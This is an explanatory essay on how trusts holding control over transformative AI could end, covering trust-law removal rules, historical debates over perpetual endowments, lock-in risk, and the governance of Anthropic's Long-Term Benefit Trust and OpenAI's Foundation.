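# How a Trust over Transformative AI Could End: Removing Trustees, Preventing Entrenchment and Setting Termination Conditions

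## What it means for a trust over powerful AI to end

A trust is an arrangement in which one party, the trustee, holds property or power that it must use for somebody else, the beneficiary. Most trusts are family arrangements, such as when a parent leaves money with a bank to manage for the children until they grow up. Some AI companies have adapted the idea. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's board each give a few people some control over a company for the good of humanity. Other proposals would have trustees hold transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution, until the world was ready to share it. The trustee could be a person, a board, a company or a state. The beneficiary is usually all of humanity, which did not choose the trustee and has no formal way to remove it.

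A trust is appealing partly because it separates control from profit. According to an article from the Oregon State Bar (2025), when a trust owns an ordinary business, the people who make the decisions do not gain directly from higher profits, so they can give weight to employees and the company's long-term health. But this does not settle how the trust ends, since a trustee with no money at stake can still grow attached to the power or sincerely believe that nobody else is fit to hold it.

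### Four endings

When someone promises that a trust over AI will be temporary, it is worth asking what exactly would stop. Four different things could.

A single trustee's term could stop, through death, resignation, removal or a fixed date. The trust carries on with somebody else in the chair.

The whole board could be replaced as a body, which steady turnover of individual members does not achieve. On a self-perpetuating board, whose sitting members choose the new ones, every seat may change hands several times in thirty years while people from the same circle of friends, with the same outlook, keep control. Replacing the whole board takes someone outside it with the power to do so.

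The mandate could end, so that the power is no longer held in trust and passes to an elected government, an international body or some other successor. A lawyer could write that change in a sentence, but transferring the power along with the knowledge and assets needed to use it takes longer. For AI, the transfer would include the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that define the model), the chips to run them, and engineers who understand both. The mandate can legally expire without any of these moving to the successor.

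A trust over powerful AI could also end because the holders destroy the capability, or because it spreads so widely that holding it gives no special advantage. Either way, nothing is left to hold in trust, though a world in which nobody has the system is very different from one in which everybody does. This kind of ending is hard to make final with AI. A bank that hands over a fund no longer has the money, but a laboratory that hands over a model's weights may keep a copy. Even if it deletes every copy, it still employs people who know how to train another model.

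### What trust law provides

Courts have dealt with unwanted trustees for centuries, so ordinary trust law is the natural place to look for removal procedures. The ACTEC Foundation's *Removal of Trustees*, by the Oklahoma lawyer Jim Milton, explains how a trustee can be removed. The trust document may provide for removal, some statutes let the beneficiaries and the settlor (the person who created the trust) agree on it, and a court may remove a trustee for cause. Removal for cause requires one of the listed grounds, such as neglect or misconduct, while removal at will requires no reason.

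In much of the United States the list comes from section 706 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that states adopt with their own changes; the Utah Code's *Removal of trustee* (2025) is a version that took effect in May of that year. In the annotated copy from the Kansas Judicial Council, the settlor, a co-trustee or a beneficiary may ask a court to act, and the court may also act unprompted. It can remove a trustee if:

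- the trustee has committed a serious breach of trust;
- the co-trustees cooperate so badly that this substantially impairs the running of the trust;
- the trustee is unfit, unwilling or persistently ineffective, and removal best serves the beneficiaries;
- circumstances have changed substantially, or all the qualified beneficiaries (roughly, those with a present or next-in-line interest) ask for removal. Here the court must also find that removal serves every beneficiary and does not conflict with a material purpose of the trust, and that a suitable successor is available.

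Nonprofit Issues' *Multiple Breaches of Trust Can Constitute "Significant Breach" to Remove Trustee* describes the case of a charitable trustee named Lipschultz, who contested his removal, arguing that nothing he had done was a serious breach, alone or taken together. The court cited the drafters' comment on the Code, under which a series of smaller breaches can justify removal even if none would do so alone. Judges are still cautious about removing trustees. A 1976 Kansas decision, cited in the Kansas annotations, treated removal as a drastic step for cases where the trust property is actually in danger.

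The request by all the qualified beneficiaries comes closest to removal without fault, but it also scales worst, because eight billion people can't all sign the same letter.

More important for a founder drafting an AI trust, nearly all of these rules are optional. According to the drafters' general comment, the trust document may change every rule in the Code's article on trustees except the court's power to demand a bond, which is a financial guarantee. Another comment mentions a reserve power for courts to act in the interests of justice, so a founder probably cannot exclude judges altogether. But a founder can narrow the grounds for removal and let sitting trustees choose their successors. If the document of a charitable trust provides no successor for an empty seat, the Code lets the charities named in the trust choose one with the attorney general's agreement, and failing that, the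 court chooses. No one has to fill a vacancy while one trustee remains, so a board of five can lawfully shrink to one unless a court adds a trustee.

The settlor can also appoint an outsider to watch the trustees. The Uniform Law Commission's *The Uniform Directed Trust Act* describes trusts in which someone other than the trustee has power over part of the administration; lawyers often call this person a trust protector. Under a bill of the Delaware General Assembly, a protector has whatever authority the trust document grants. Pennsylvania's list of possible powers, which CounselStack reproduces, includes appointing and removing trustees, settling disagreements among them, reducing their powers, and naming successor protectors. A protector with all these powers effectively controls the trust, and the power to name successors lets protectors perpetuate themselves just as a self-perpetuating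 board does.

The Delaware Code allows trusts that have a declared purpose instead of a beneficiary, with a person called an enforcer to hold the trustees to that purpose. If the trust document names no enforcer, or the last one resigns, the state's Court of Chancery appoints one. By default, a person can also petition the court to install or remove an enforcer, but only if that person has an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest". Where the purpose is the good of humanity, a general public interest is the only kind most people have. The document may also give one person the exclusive right to sue, so whether outsiders can ever bring such a trust before a judge depends heavily on what the founder wrote into it.

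The law also limits trusts by time. The traditional rule against perpetuities voids a gift in trust if it might take hold more than 21 years after the death of the last relevant person who was alive when the trust began. The rule sets no expiry date for the trust itself, but in practice it keeps most private family trusts to about a century or less. Several US states have since relaxed or abolished it. Charitable trusts may last forever, and the limit for non-charitable purpose trusts ranges from 21 years in some states to no limit in others. A trust over AI would therefore belong with the trusts for large public purposes, which the older law treated most leniently, rather than with family trusts, which it treated most strictly.

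### The quarrel over permanence

That leniency has had critics for a long time. In *Foundation*, a 1756 article for the French *Encyclopédie*, Turgot, later Louis XVI's finance minister, attacked permanent endowments for hospitals, convents and schools. He doubted that founders could foresee the effects of their gifts, and argued that even a wise founder cannot pass on zeal. Visitors to a hospital ward feel horror and pity, but the attendants who work there every day hand out food and medicine without interest. Inspectors do not solve this, because idle ones will not expose idleness and greedy ones will take a share, so "supervisors themselves would need to be supervised". Needs also change, and Europe was still covered with leper hospitals although leprosy had almost vanished. Such bodies outlived their use because some people lived off them, while others took a long time to notice the problem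 and even longer to act.

Turgot concluded that a government may redirect or abolish old foundations, since "no work of man is made for immortality". He preferred voluntary subscriptions, which lapse unless donors still see a reason to renew them, to foundations, which continue until someone is willing to close them. In effect he was choosing a default at expiry, the rule for what happens if nobody decides anything.

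John Stuart Mill partly agreed. In his 1869 essay "Endowments" he called it superstition to let a man who owned some land five hundred years ago dictate its use for as long as the nation lasts. But by then reformers wanted to ban gifts to public causes unless they went through a body under public control, and Mill thought this would give control of education and charity to whichever majority held Parliament. A permanent or long-lasting endowment protects a purpose that the majority finds silly. His example was a bequest for an animal hospital, which newspapers were mocking and which he thought would be highly useful. Endowments also need time to show whether they work because, as Mill wrote, "Trial alone can decide whether any particular experiment is successful."

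His compromise was a protected term of perhaps fifty or a hundred years. During that term the state could set aside the founder's wishes only to prevent clear harm to the public, not just because it had thought of a better use for the money. Afterwards the state could change the purpose entirely, provided the new purpose was also a lasting one, so that a government short of cash could not spend the fund on its running costs.

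The blog essay *Perpetual Foundations* (2020) takes a more suspicious view of the debate. It replies to *Just Giving*, a book by the political theorist Rob Reich that revives Mill's complaint against perpetual foundations. The essay argues that talk of the dead ruling the living is misleading, since Mill's actual opponents were living clergymen who depended on the endowments. On its account, a power to reorganise foundations takes control from one set of living people and gives it to another, which today might mean letting the party in office redirect Harvard's endowment. This doesn't show that trusts should last for ever, but it does show that a proposal to end a trust is incomplete until somebody says who gets the power next and why they would use it better. Those questions matter much more when the asset is transformative AI.

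### When the trustee is stronger than the court

Turgot and Mill disagreed about when the state should step in, but neither doubted that it could. The French king had restricted new foundations by an edict of 1749, and the House of Commons had just voted to disendow the Irish Protestant Church when Mill wrote. The convents and the bishops could not resist by force. Similarly, when a judge orders a trustee's removal under section 706, the bank obeys and the old trustee loses access to the account.

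A trustee holding decisive AI, meaning a system that gives its holder a lead over every rival, including governments, might be able to defy an order to hand it over. The trustee could have better intelligence and cyber defences than the officials sent to enforce the order, and perhaps better weapons. It might not need to defy them openly. If the state's hospitals, tax office and armed forces all ran on the trustee's systems, ministers would think hard before enforcing the order. And whoever had to judge whether the time for handover had come would probably depend on the trustee for the facts.

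The worst version of this is lock-in, in which those who hold power can keep it, or keep their values in force, indefinitely. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence would make extreme forms of lock-in technically feasible. It claims that such AI could preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values, without error, far into the future, and that institutions built on it could, with high probability, competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

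A regime with a 1% chance of falling in any given year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need to cut the yearly risk to about one in 1.4 million. No human government has come anywhere near this, because founders die, their successors care about other things, and staff get bored or take bribes. AI could remove most of those causes. Software doesn't age, an exact copy can replace a damaged one, and operators could check a system for drift against the original and reset it. Turgot considered fading zeal an incurable defect of foundations, but it has also ended many bad institutions, and an AI-run institution's zeal might not fade.

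Even if lock-in is feasible, it may not be likely. Someone would have to build the institution, give it the goals they actually wanted, and fend off every rival while doing so. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI may make this the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of that case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. He called his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel co-wrote *AGI and Lock-In*, which partly fills that gap but argues for feasibility and leaves the probability open. A much weaker claim is enough here, because a trustee who could hold on for fifty years against everyone's wishes would already have turned the trust into something else.

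### The dilemma and six questions

If the trust is easy to end, some outside group has an override, a power to change or cancel the trust without the trustees' consent. Anyone who wants the AI, perhaps investors, a president or a foreign intelligence service, then only has to capture that group. The founders can guard against this with entrenchment, arrangements that make the trustees or the trust itself hard to remove or change. But then nobody can remove a board that turns out to be foolish or corrupt, and the trust may become permanent rule.

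One compromise, Mill's, is to make a trust hard to end early and easy to end late. This suits a school better than it suits AI, because a fifty-year term is very long given how fast the technology changes, and the trustees may be at their strongest when it ends. If so, the handover would have to start while outsiders could still compel it, which is also when the case for leaving the trustees alone looks best.

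How far an arrangement escapes the dilemma depends on its details. Asking the same six questions reveals those details whether the trustee is a company board, a colonial power or a laboratory with a locked freezer.

1. Who appoints the trustees? If they appoint one another, a change of faces may change nothing else.
2. Who can remove them, and on what grounds? Removal at will makes the remover the real master. Removal for cause protects a trustee who breaks no rule and does the job badly.
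3. What ends the trust? The termination condition may be a date, an achievement or a decision by a named body. A date is easy to read but takes no account of whether the world is ready, and an achievement invites argument about whether it has happened.
4. Who certifies that the condition holds? A certifier who is also the trustee, or who depends on the trustee for information or money, has reasons to keep finding that the time has not come.
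5. What happens by default? If the trust lapses unless somebody renews it, delay works against the trustee. If it continues unless somebody stops it, delay works in the trustee's favour.
6. Who can enforce the end? For a bank, a court order is enough. For a trustee with decisive AI it would have to be somebody who controls a thing the trustee cannot do without, such as chips, electricity, skilled staff or the keys to the data centre.

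## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Shareholders got a claim on future profits but almost no say in running the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to appoint most of Anthropic's board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors.

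Before the listing, Anthropic wrote a first version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021, and it set up the present trust in 2023. Anthropic explained that year that under ordinary corporate law only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which pushes directors towards profit. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, a Delaware legal form that lets directors weigh profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. But the form only permits directors to weigh the two, and people outside the company whom AI might harm have no way to punish directors who do it badly. So Anthropic created a new kind of stockholder whose job is to look after the public purpose.

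The trust's property is a single share with unusual rights. Anthropic holds the money, the model weights and the computing contracts, and it employs the staff. If the trust ended, nothing would pass to humanity or to any government. Anthropic would keep running the same systems, and somebody else would choose most of its directors.

### Who votes on what

Anthropic closed its share sale on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes five classes of stock. Some of the conditions in the table come from Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The count of board seats comes from Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), a reading of the final prospectus.

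| Class | Holder | Votes | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors, four of seven | No expiry date |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes, enough to fill the other three seats | Lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | The holder loses it on joining a rival |
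| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | No expiry |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

The trust and the founders hold majorities in different votes. The founders' 50.1% decides matters put to stockholders generally, such as shareholder proposals, and selling more ordinary shares does not dilute it. The trust's share does not count in those votes, and the founders' share does not count in the election of the trust's four directors.

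A few people can decide for either side. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that the founders' company decides by majority, so any four of the seven founders control the 50.1%. If no majority agrees, their share is split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Three trustees are a majority of the trust's full board of five.

The employees' Class E share matters a good deal to who can overrule the trustees. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found the rule that takes the share away from anyone who leaves for a competitor.

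### What the trustees can do with one share

If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a model without testing it properly, they could not forbid the release. Anthropic's IPO filing explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They would have to work through the board, in stages.

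The trustees first need to know about the release. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the trust for Anthropic, described its terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023 on Harvard's corporate governance forum. They wrote that the trustees may ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or where the effort would clearly exceed the benefit. It must also give the trustees advance notice of certain major actions.

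The trustees can then advise the directors they elected. If advice fails, the trustees can remove a director and elect another. Four directors who agree can direct or replace the chief executive.

That last stage depends on the trustees controlling all four of the trust's seats. Zinner reports that one of the four requires additional approval. The trustees can therefore freely fill only three of the seven seats, one short of a majority. If whoever gives that approval sides with management, the trustees might be unable to fill the fourth seat with the person they want.

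An empty seat can do the same damage. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong from October 2026, examines the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding legal document) as it stood before the listing. Jay Kreps, one of the directors chosen by the trust, had resigned in May, and more than four months later the trustees had not replaced him. That left six directors, three of them chosen by the trust, and under that certificate the chief executive broke ties. For those months the trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to, even though no opponent had acted against it.

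### A board that elects itself

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have appointed new ones themselves. According to Zinner, this requires a majority of the sitting trustees, and each trustee serves a one-year term that the others may renew any number of times.

Morley and his co-authors compare the Trust's self-perpetuating board to the boards of hospitals and other nonprofits that earn their income from customers. Nobody can pack such a board by winning an election or buying shares. Even an investor with a third of Anthropic's stock gets no vote on the next trustee. For the same reason, when the members make a mistake, they are normally the only people who can correct it.

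Anthropic does have a voice in choosing trustees. In 2023 the trustees had to consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments and consider their views, and when Anthropic announced a later trustee, it still described new trustees as chosen "in consultation with Anthropic." The final prospectus requires advance notice to the board's nominating committee. Companies on Nasdaq normally need independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic used the exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder. She therefore hears about candidates for trustee before they take office, although the trust is supposed to check her work. Notice is weaker than a veto, though the difference may feel slight in a small group whose members have to work together.

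On a full board of five, a three-member faction could take over within a year. If A, B and C think alike and D and E regularly disagree with them, the outcome depends on when the terms end. If all five end on the same day and everyone may vote on every seat, A, B and C can decline to renew D and E by three votes to two, without giving a reason, and elect two friends the same day. They would wait at most twelve months for that day. If the terms end on different dates scattered at random through the year, the later of D's and E's dates is on average eight months away. Once D and E are replaced, the whole board thinks alike and can renew itself indefinitely.

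Small procedural rules can change this. Suppose trustees may not vote on their own renewal, their terms end on different dates, and a tied vote leaves the seat empty. If D's or E's term ends first, A, B and C win the vote three to one and control the board from then on. But if a majority member's term ends first, say A's, the other four split two against two and A is out. They also can't agree on a replacement, so the next term to end decides which side wins. If it is D's or E's, B and C win two to one. If it is B's or C's, the dissenters win. With terms ending in random order, the original majority wins with probability 2/5 + (3/5 × 1/2), or 70%, and the dissenters take over the trust in the other 30% of cases. A rule that kept trustees in office until they were replaced would remove the dissenters' chance of winning.

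The lawyers justified one-year terms as a way to have peers re-evaluate each trustee often. This makes it easier to replace a trustee who is lazy or erratic. But it also means that, in effect, a trustee's colleagues can remove them at will once a year, which makes it harder for a lone dissenter to resist the majority. Longer, staggered terms would protect dissenters, but they would also protect bad trustees.

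Vacancies leave fewer trustees to make decisions. In a 2026 comment on LessWrong, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston counted only three trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke. With three in office, two can choose the next trustee. A fourth, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, joined in October, and one seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

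### Turnover without cloning

The trust's short record does not suggest that trustees are choosing successors like themselves, another risk for a board that picks its own members. Of the five trustees of 2023, only Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. The first group included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation. Their successors are the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist who advises the US government on security.

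The trustees are distinguished, but AI safety specialists are no longer among them. Kingston worried that the trust now covered foreign policy and economic disruption reasonably well but the loss of human control over AI much less well, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning of that danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

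Anthropic's stated mix of expertise for trustees is AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, so a trust without a safety specialist breaks no announced rule. Still, a series of sensible appointments can move a board away from its founders' intentions without anyone planning it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the trustees' own preferences or the company's advice shaped those appointments.

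### The override

The 2023 documents allowed for the possibility that the whole design was a mistake. Morley and his co-authors describe three ways to make changes that would materially alter the trust or its rights:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
2. The trustees and the company's directors agree to it. This was open only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, and it is easy to see why, since from then on the trustees would be seeking consent from people they had appointed.
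3. A supermajority of stockholders makes the change without the trustees' consent.

The third is the override, which the lawyers called a failsafe. The supermajority it requires grows over time. Neither the lawyers nor Anthropic gave the percentages in their 2023 accounts, but both explained why it grows. Early on, the company would have little experience of the trust and might need to fix it. Later it would know more and its technology would be more powerful, so it would matter more that investors couldn't easily switch the trust off.

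This is close to the reverse of Mill's compromise for endowments, since Anthropic's trust was easiest to undo in its first years and becomes harder to undo as it ages. For AI there is something to be said for Anthropic's order, because the temptation to scrap a safety body grows with the money at stake. Its weakness is that evidence of a bad trust also arrives late. Trustees who behave well while little depends on them, and badly when a great deal does, would show their faults only once the threshold had reached its highest point. (Some proposals for AI trustees turn the ratchet round, so that each renewal of the trustee's power needs a larger vote than the last.)

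By 2026 outsiders disagreed about whether the override still existed, partly because two documents govern the trust. The certificate of incorporation defines what the Class T share can do. The trust agreement governs the trustees, including how they take office and how others may change the rules. In the certificate in force in October 2026, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shares. Loops inferred that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which no outsider had then seen. Fortune (2026) had reported in June on an academic paper that described a supermajority of investors as having the power to terminate the trust, a power the magazine called a kill switch.

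The two findings are compatible. Protecting the Class T stock from cancellation in the certificate achieves little if others can rewrite the agreement that binds the stock's holder. They could replace the trustees, or oblige them to vote as instructed, without changing Class T.

The listing then changed who the stockholders were. In September The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the founders' special class. With that class in place, all Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote. If the override still worked as a percentage of general votes, outside investors could not reach any supermajority without the founders, even if they all voted together. The founders would also need allies. At a threshold of two-thirds, chosen only for illustration, they would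 be 16.6 points short and would need about a third of the Class A votes. At 85% they would need about 70% of them. The founders already hold some of those votes, since each also owns around 240 million Class A shares.

Mowshowitz's reading of the filing suggests a more direct arrangement, in which the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would explain why Anthropic created a class of employee stock that carries no economic rights and votes only on a few matters. On this reading, the failsafe that protected investors from the trustees in 2023 still exists, but the founders and employees now hold it, even though the trust exists to check them.

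The employees' part in an override is more reassuring the more independently they would vote. They may well care about the mission more than investors do, and an override that needs thousands of them is harder to arrange quietly than one that needs a handful of funds. But the founders lead the company that employs them, and anyone who resigns in protest and joins a rival loses their vote.

### When the founders go

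The founders' special share lapses automatically when fewer than three founders are left, and only the number of founders and the passage of ninety days have to be certified. The trust's special share continues unless somebody acts. Anthropic's 2023 account gives no date or achievement, such as a treaty or a safe way of sharing the technology, at which the trust's work would be finished.

Once the founders' share is gone, ordinary shareholders will control the general vote. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, estimates that this could be five years away or thirty. Shareholders would not quickly gain control of the three seats the founders used to fill because, according to the Reuters report, the board would then split into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, with only about a third of directors up for election each year. Companies once adopted such staggered boards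 to slow hostile takeovers, and many large US firms have since dropped them because they make directors less responsive to shareholders.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. The trustees would still elect a majority, with no founders to counterbalance them. If the override requires the founders' consent, among other conditions, then when their share lapses, either the right to consent passes to someone else or the override lapses too. In the second case the trustees would become irremovable just as they became most powerful.

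The filing also provides for the trust's Class T share to be eliminated or transferred, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission acquired the share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic had roughly this protection before the trust existed, and it created the trust because it judged in 2023 that the public benefit form alone was not enough for the problems it foresaw.

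### Powerless, or impossible to remove?

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic presented the trust as a reason to believe the company would put safety before profit, but it had never shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

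A few weeks before the listing, people on the investors' side complained that the trust had too much power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described an opaque body with enormous influence that could fill the board and block important decisions under undisclosed rules. The article may overstate the trust's power to block decisions. The lawyers' 2023 account mentions advance notice of important decisions but no veto, and loops assumed that the trustees would have to stop such a decision through the directors they elect.

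Anthropic's 2023 account addresses the first charge. The company called the trust an experiment, said such things are rarely right the first time, and described the rising supermajorities as the way to keep the trust adjustable without letting investors undo it easily. The lawyers' account answers the second charge by citing the trustees' one-year terms, their duty to consult the company, and the right of the company and of groups of large, long-standing stockholders to enforce the trust. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on the governance plan in the filing.

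AI Lab Watch was right that the trust's strength depended on a supermajority clause nobody could inspect. Its fear that outside investors would use that clause looks weaker since the listing, because the founders' votes now stand in the way. The remaining concern is the founders. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the trustees can overrule management only as long as the founders and employees allow it. Neither the public nor ordinary shareholders can remove a trustee, so the charge that nobody can remove them is true of everyone except the small group inside the company.

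Both charges were strengthened by secrecy, which the listing has reduced. The trust agreement was private when loops and the Journal were writing. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits filed on October 26 includes "the trust and founder agreements", so the text that governs removal and amendment is now public. The certificate that loops read also referred to a Voting Agreement, which the trust seems to have joined and which might bind its choice of directors. Rijo's inventory doesn't list a Voting Agreement, though it does list a stockholders' agreement that may have replaced it. The inventory also doesn't list the agreement on the trustees' access to information.

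In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board, but for a while it was hard to establish who they were. Kingston first counted Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, then decided that the company was more likely counting Daniela Amodei. Loops concluded by process of elimination that Liddell was one of them.

According to the 2023 account, the company and its larger long-term stockholders could take the trustees to court, but the public has no such right. OpenAI's nonprofit has to deal with the state attorney general, who can act for the public.

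## OpenAI's board and the attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money. Investors could earn a capped return but had no vote on the nonprofit's board. The board controlled the whole enterprise and could dismiss the chief executive at will, which it did in November 2023.

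### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, four of the board's six members voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and to remove the president, Greg Brockman, as chair. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

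Hardly anyone disputed the directors' right to fire Altman, yet by late Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. A law firm that the new board hired to review the firing concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct had not obliged them to remove him.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computers and held a licence to its technology. It had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal minutes before the public. On Sunday night the directors named Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as their second interim chief executive in three days. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's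 770 or so employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them.

The directors could have refused to give in. They would have kept the nonprofit and the model weights, but few staff. Microsoft would have had the people who could build the next model, the computers to train it on and a licence to the existing models, and it owed humanity no duty. According to press accounts, Toner told OpenAI's executives that the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission. That might be right if closing the company stopped the work, but here the work was about to move to Microsoft. Using the power of removal to the full would have left the directors with very little to oversee.

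More than nine in ten of the people who knew the company best thought the directors were wrong, which is some reason to see the revolt as a useful check. But many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal had put that sale in doubt. The directors also never gave the staff a case to weigh. Toner did not say publicly until May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. With that evidence, a successor ready to start and some assurance about the share sale, the directors might have won over some of the staff.

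Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty. If the board removed the chief executive, Amazon or Google, which both supply Anthropic with computing power, could make the offer that Microsoft made.

### What Delaware and California settled

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic uses, and the nonprofit would pay for work in health care, education and science. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had opened a review two months earlier. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and by Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In October 2025 both attorneys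 general agreed not to object to the new plan, in return for 20 commitments from OpenAI.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the state's copy of the terms. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N shares in the new company. (Anthropic's Class N shares, which carry almost no votes, are unrelated.) As long as the Foundation holds these shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or its main assets, and in most cases to issue other shares that carry a vote on directors.

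The Foundation shares the power to remove company directors with ordinary shareholders. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers at two advocacy groups, shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the ordinary shares at the time, so if every share voted, the other holders would have needed about 90% of their own votes to reach two-thirds without the Foundation's support. If new share issues cut that stake to 15%, they would need about 78%. The Foundation would still appoint the replacements.

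The problem with the Foundation's own power is that most of the people who exercise it also sit on the company's board. When the deal closed, only one Foundation director did not. The settlement required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's original trustees, took that seat in September 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, counts two independent directors out of eleven. If removing a company director takes a simple majority of the eleven, those two need four more votes, all from company directors who would be judging a colleague or themselves.

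Not For Private Gain argues that if the shared directors put the company first, the Foundation's power does little except protect them from big shareholders such as Microsoft. An outside trustee's right to choose the board would then entrench management. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering powers like the Foundation's as a defence against a hostile takeover by Elon Musk.

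The Foundation's strongest remaining power is over safety. Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security issues. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board but may attend all the company's board meetings. If the Foundation and the company disagree about which staff, research or models the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. Anthropic, by contrast, may refuse some of its trustees' requests for information.

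OpenAI has not published the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so outsiders do not know exactly which decisions count as safety decisions. The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company's growth, whereas Anthropic's trustees are meant to be financially disinterested. It holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could tempt the committee to favour speed.

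### How the Foundation could give up control

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides when, "if ever," to relinquish Class N. This is the termination condition for most of the trust, and the trustee itself controls it. There is no date or required achievement, so the arrangement continues if nobody acts.

The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, or a charter amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors or materially weaken Class N. Moving either headquarters out of California requires the same notice. The 21 days begin only once the notice contains all the material facts, and Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine it. He cannot veto the transaction, so if he objects he must persuade OpenAI to drop it or go to court, and three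 weeks is not long to prepare a case against one of the most valuable companies in the world.

Even the duty to give notice does not clearly cover a board that surrenders its Class N shares. A surrender would not necessarily amend anything, so the clause on amendments might not apply. It would presumably count as a change of control, but the memorandum does not define that term.

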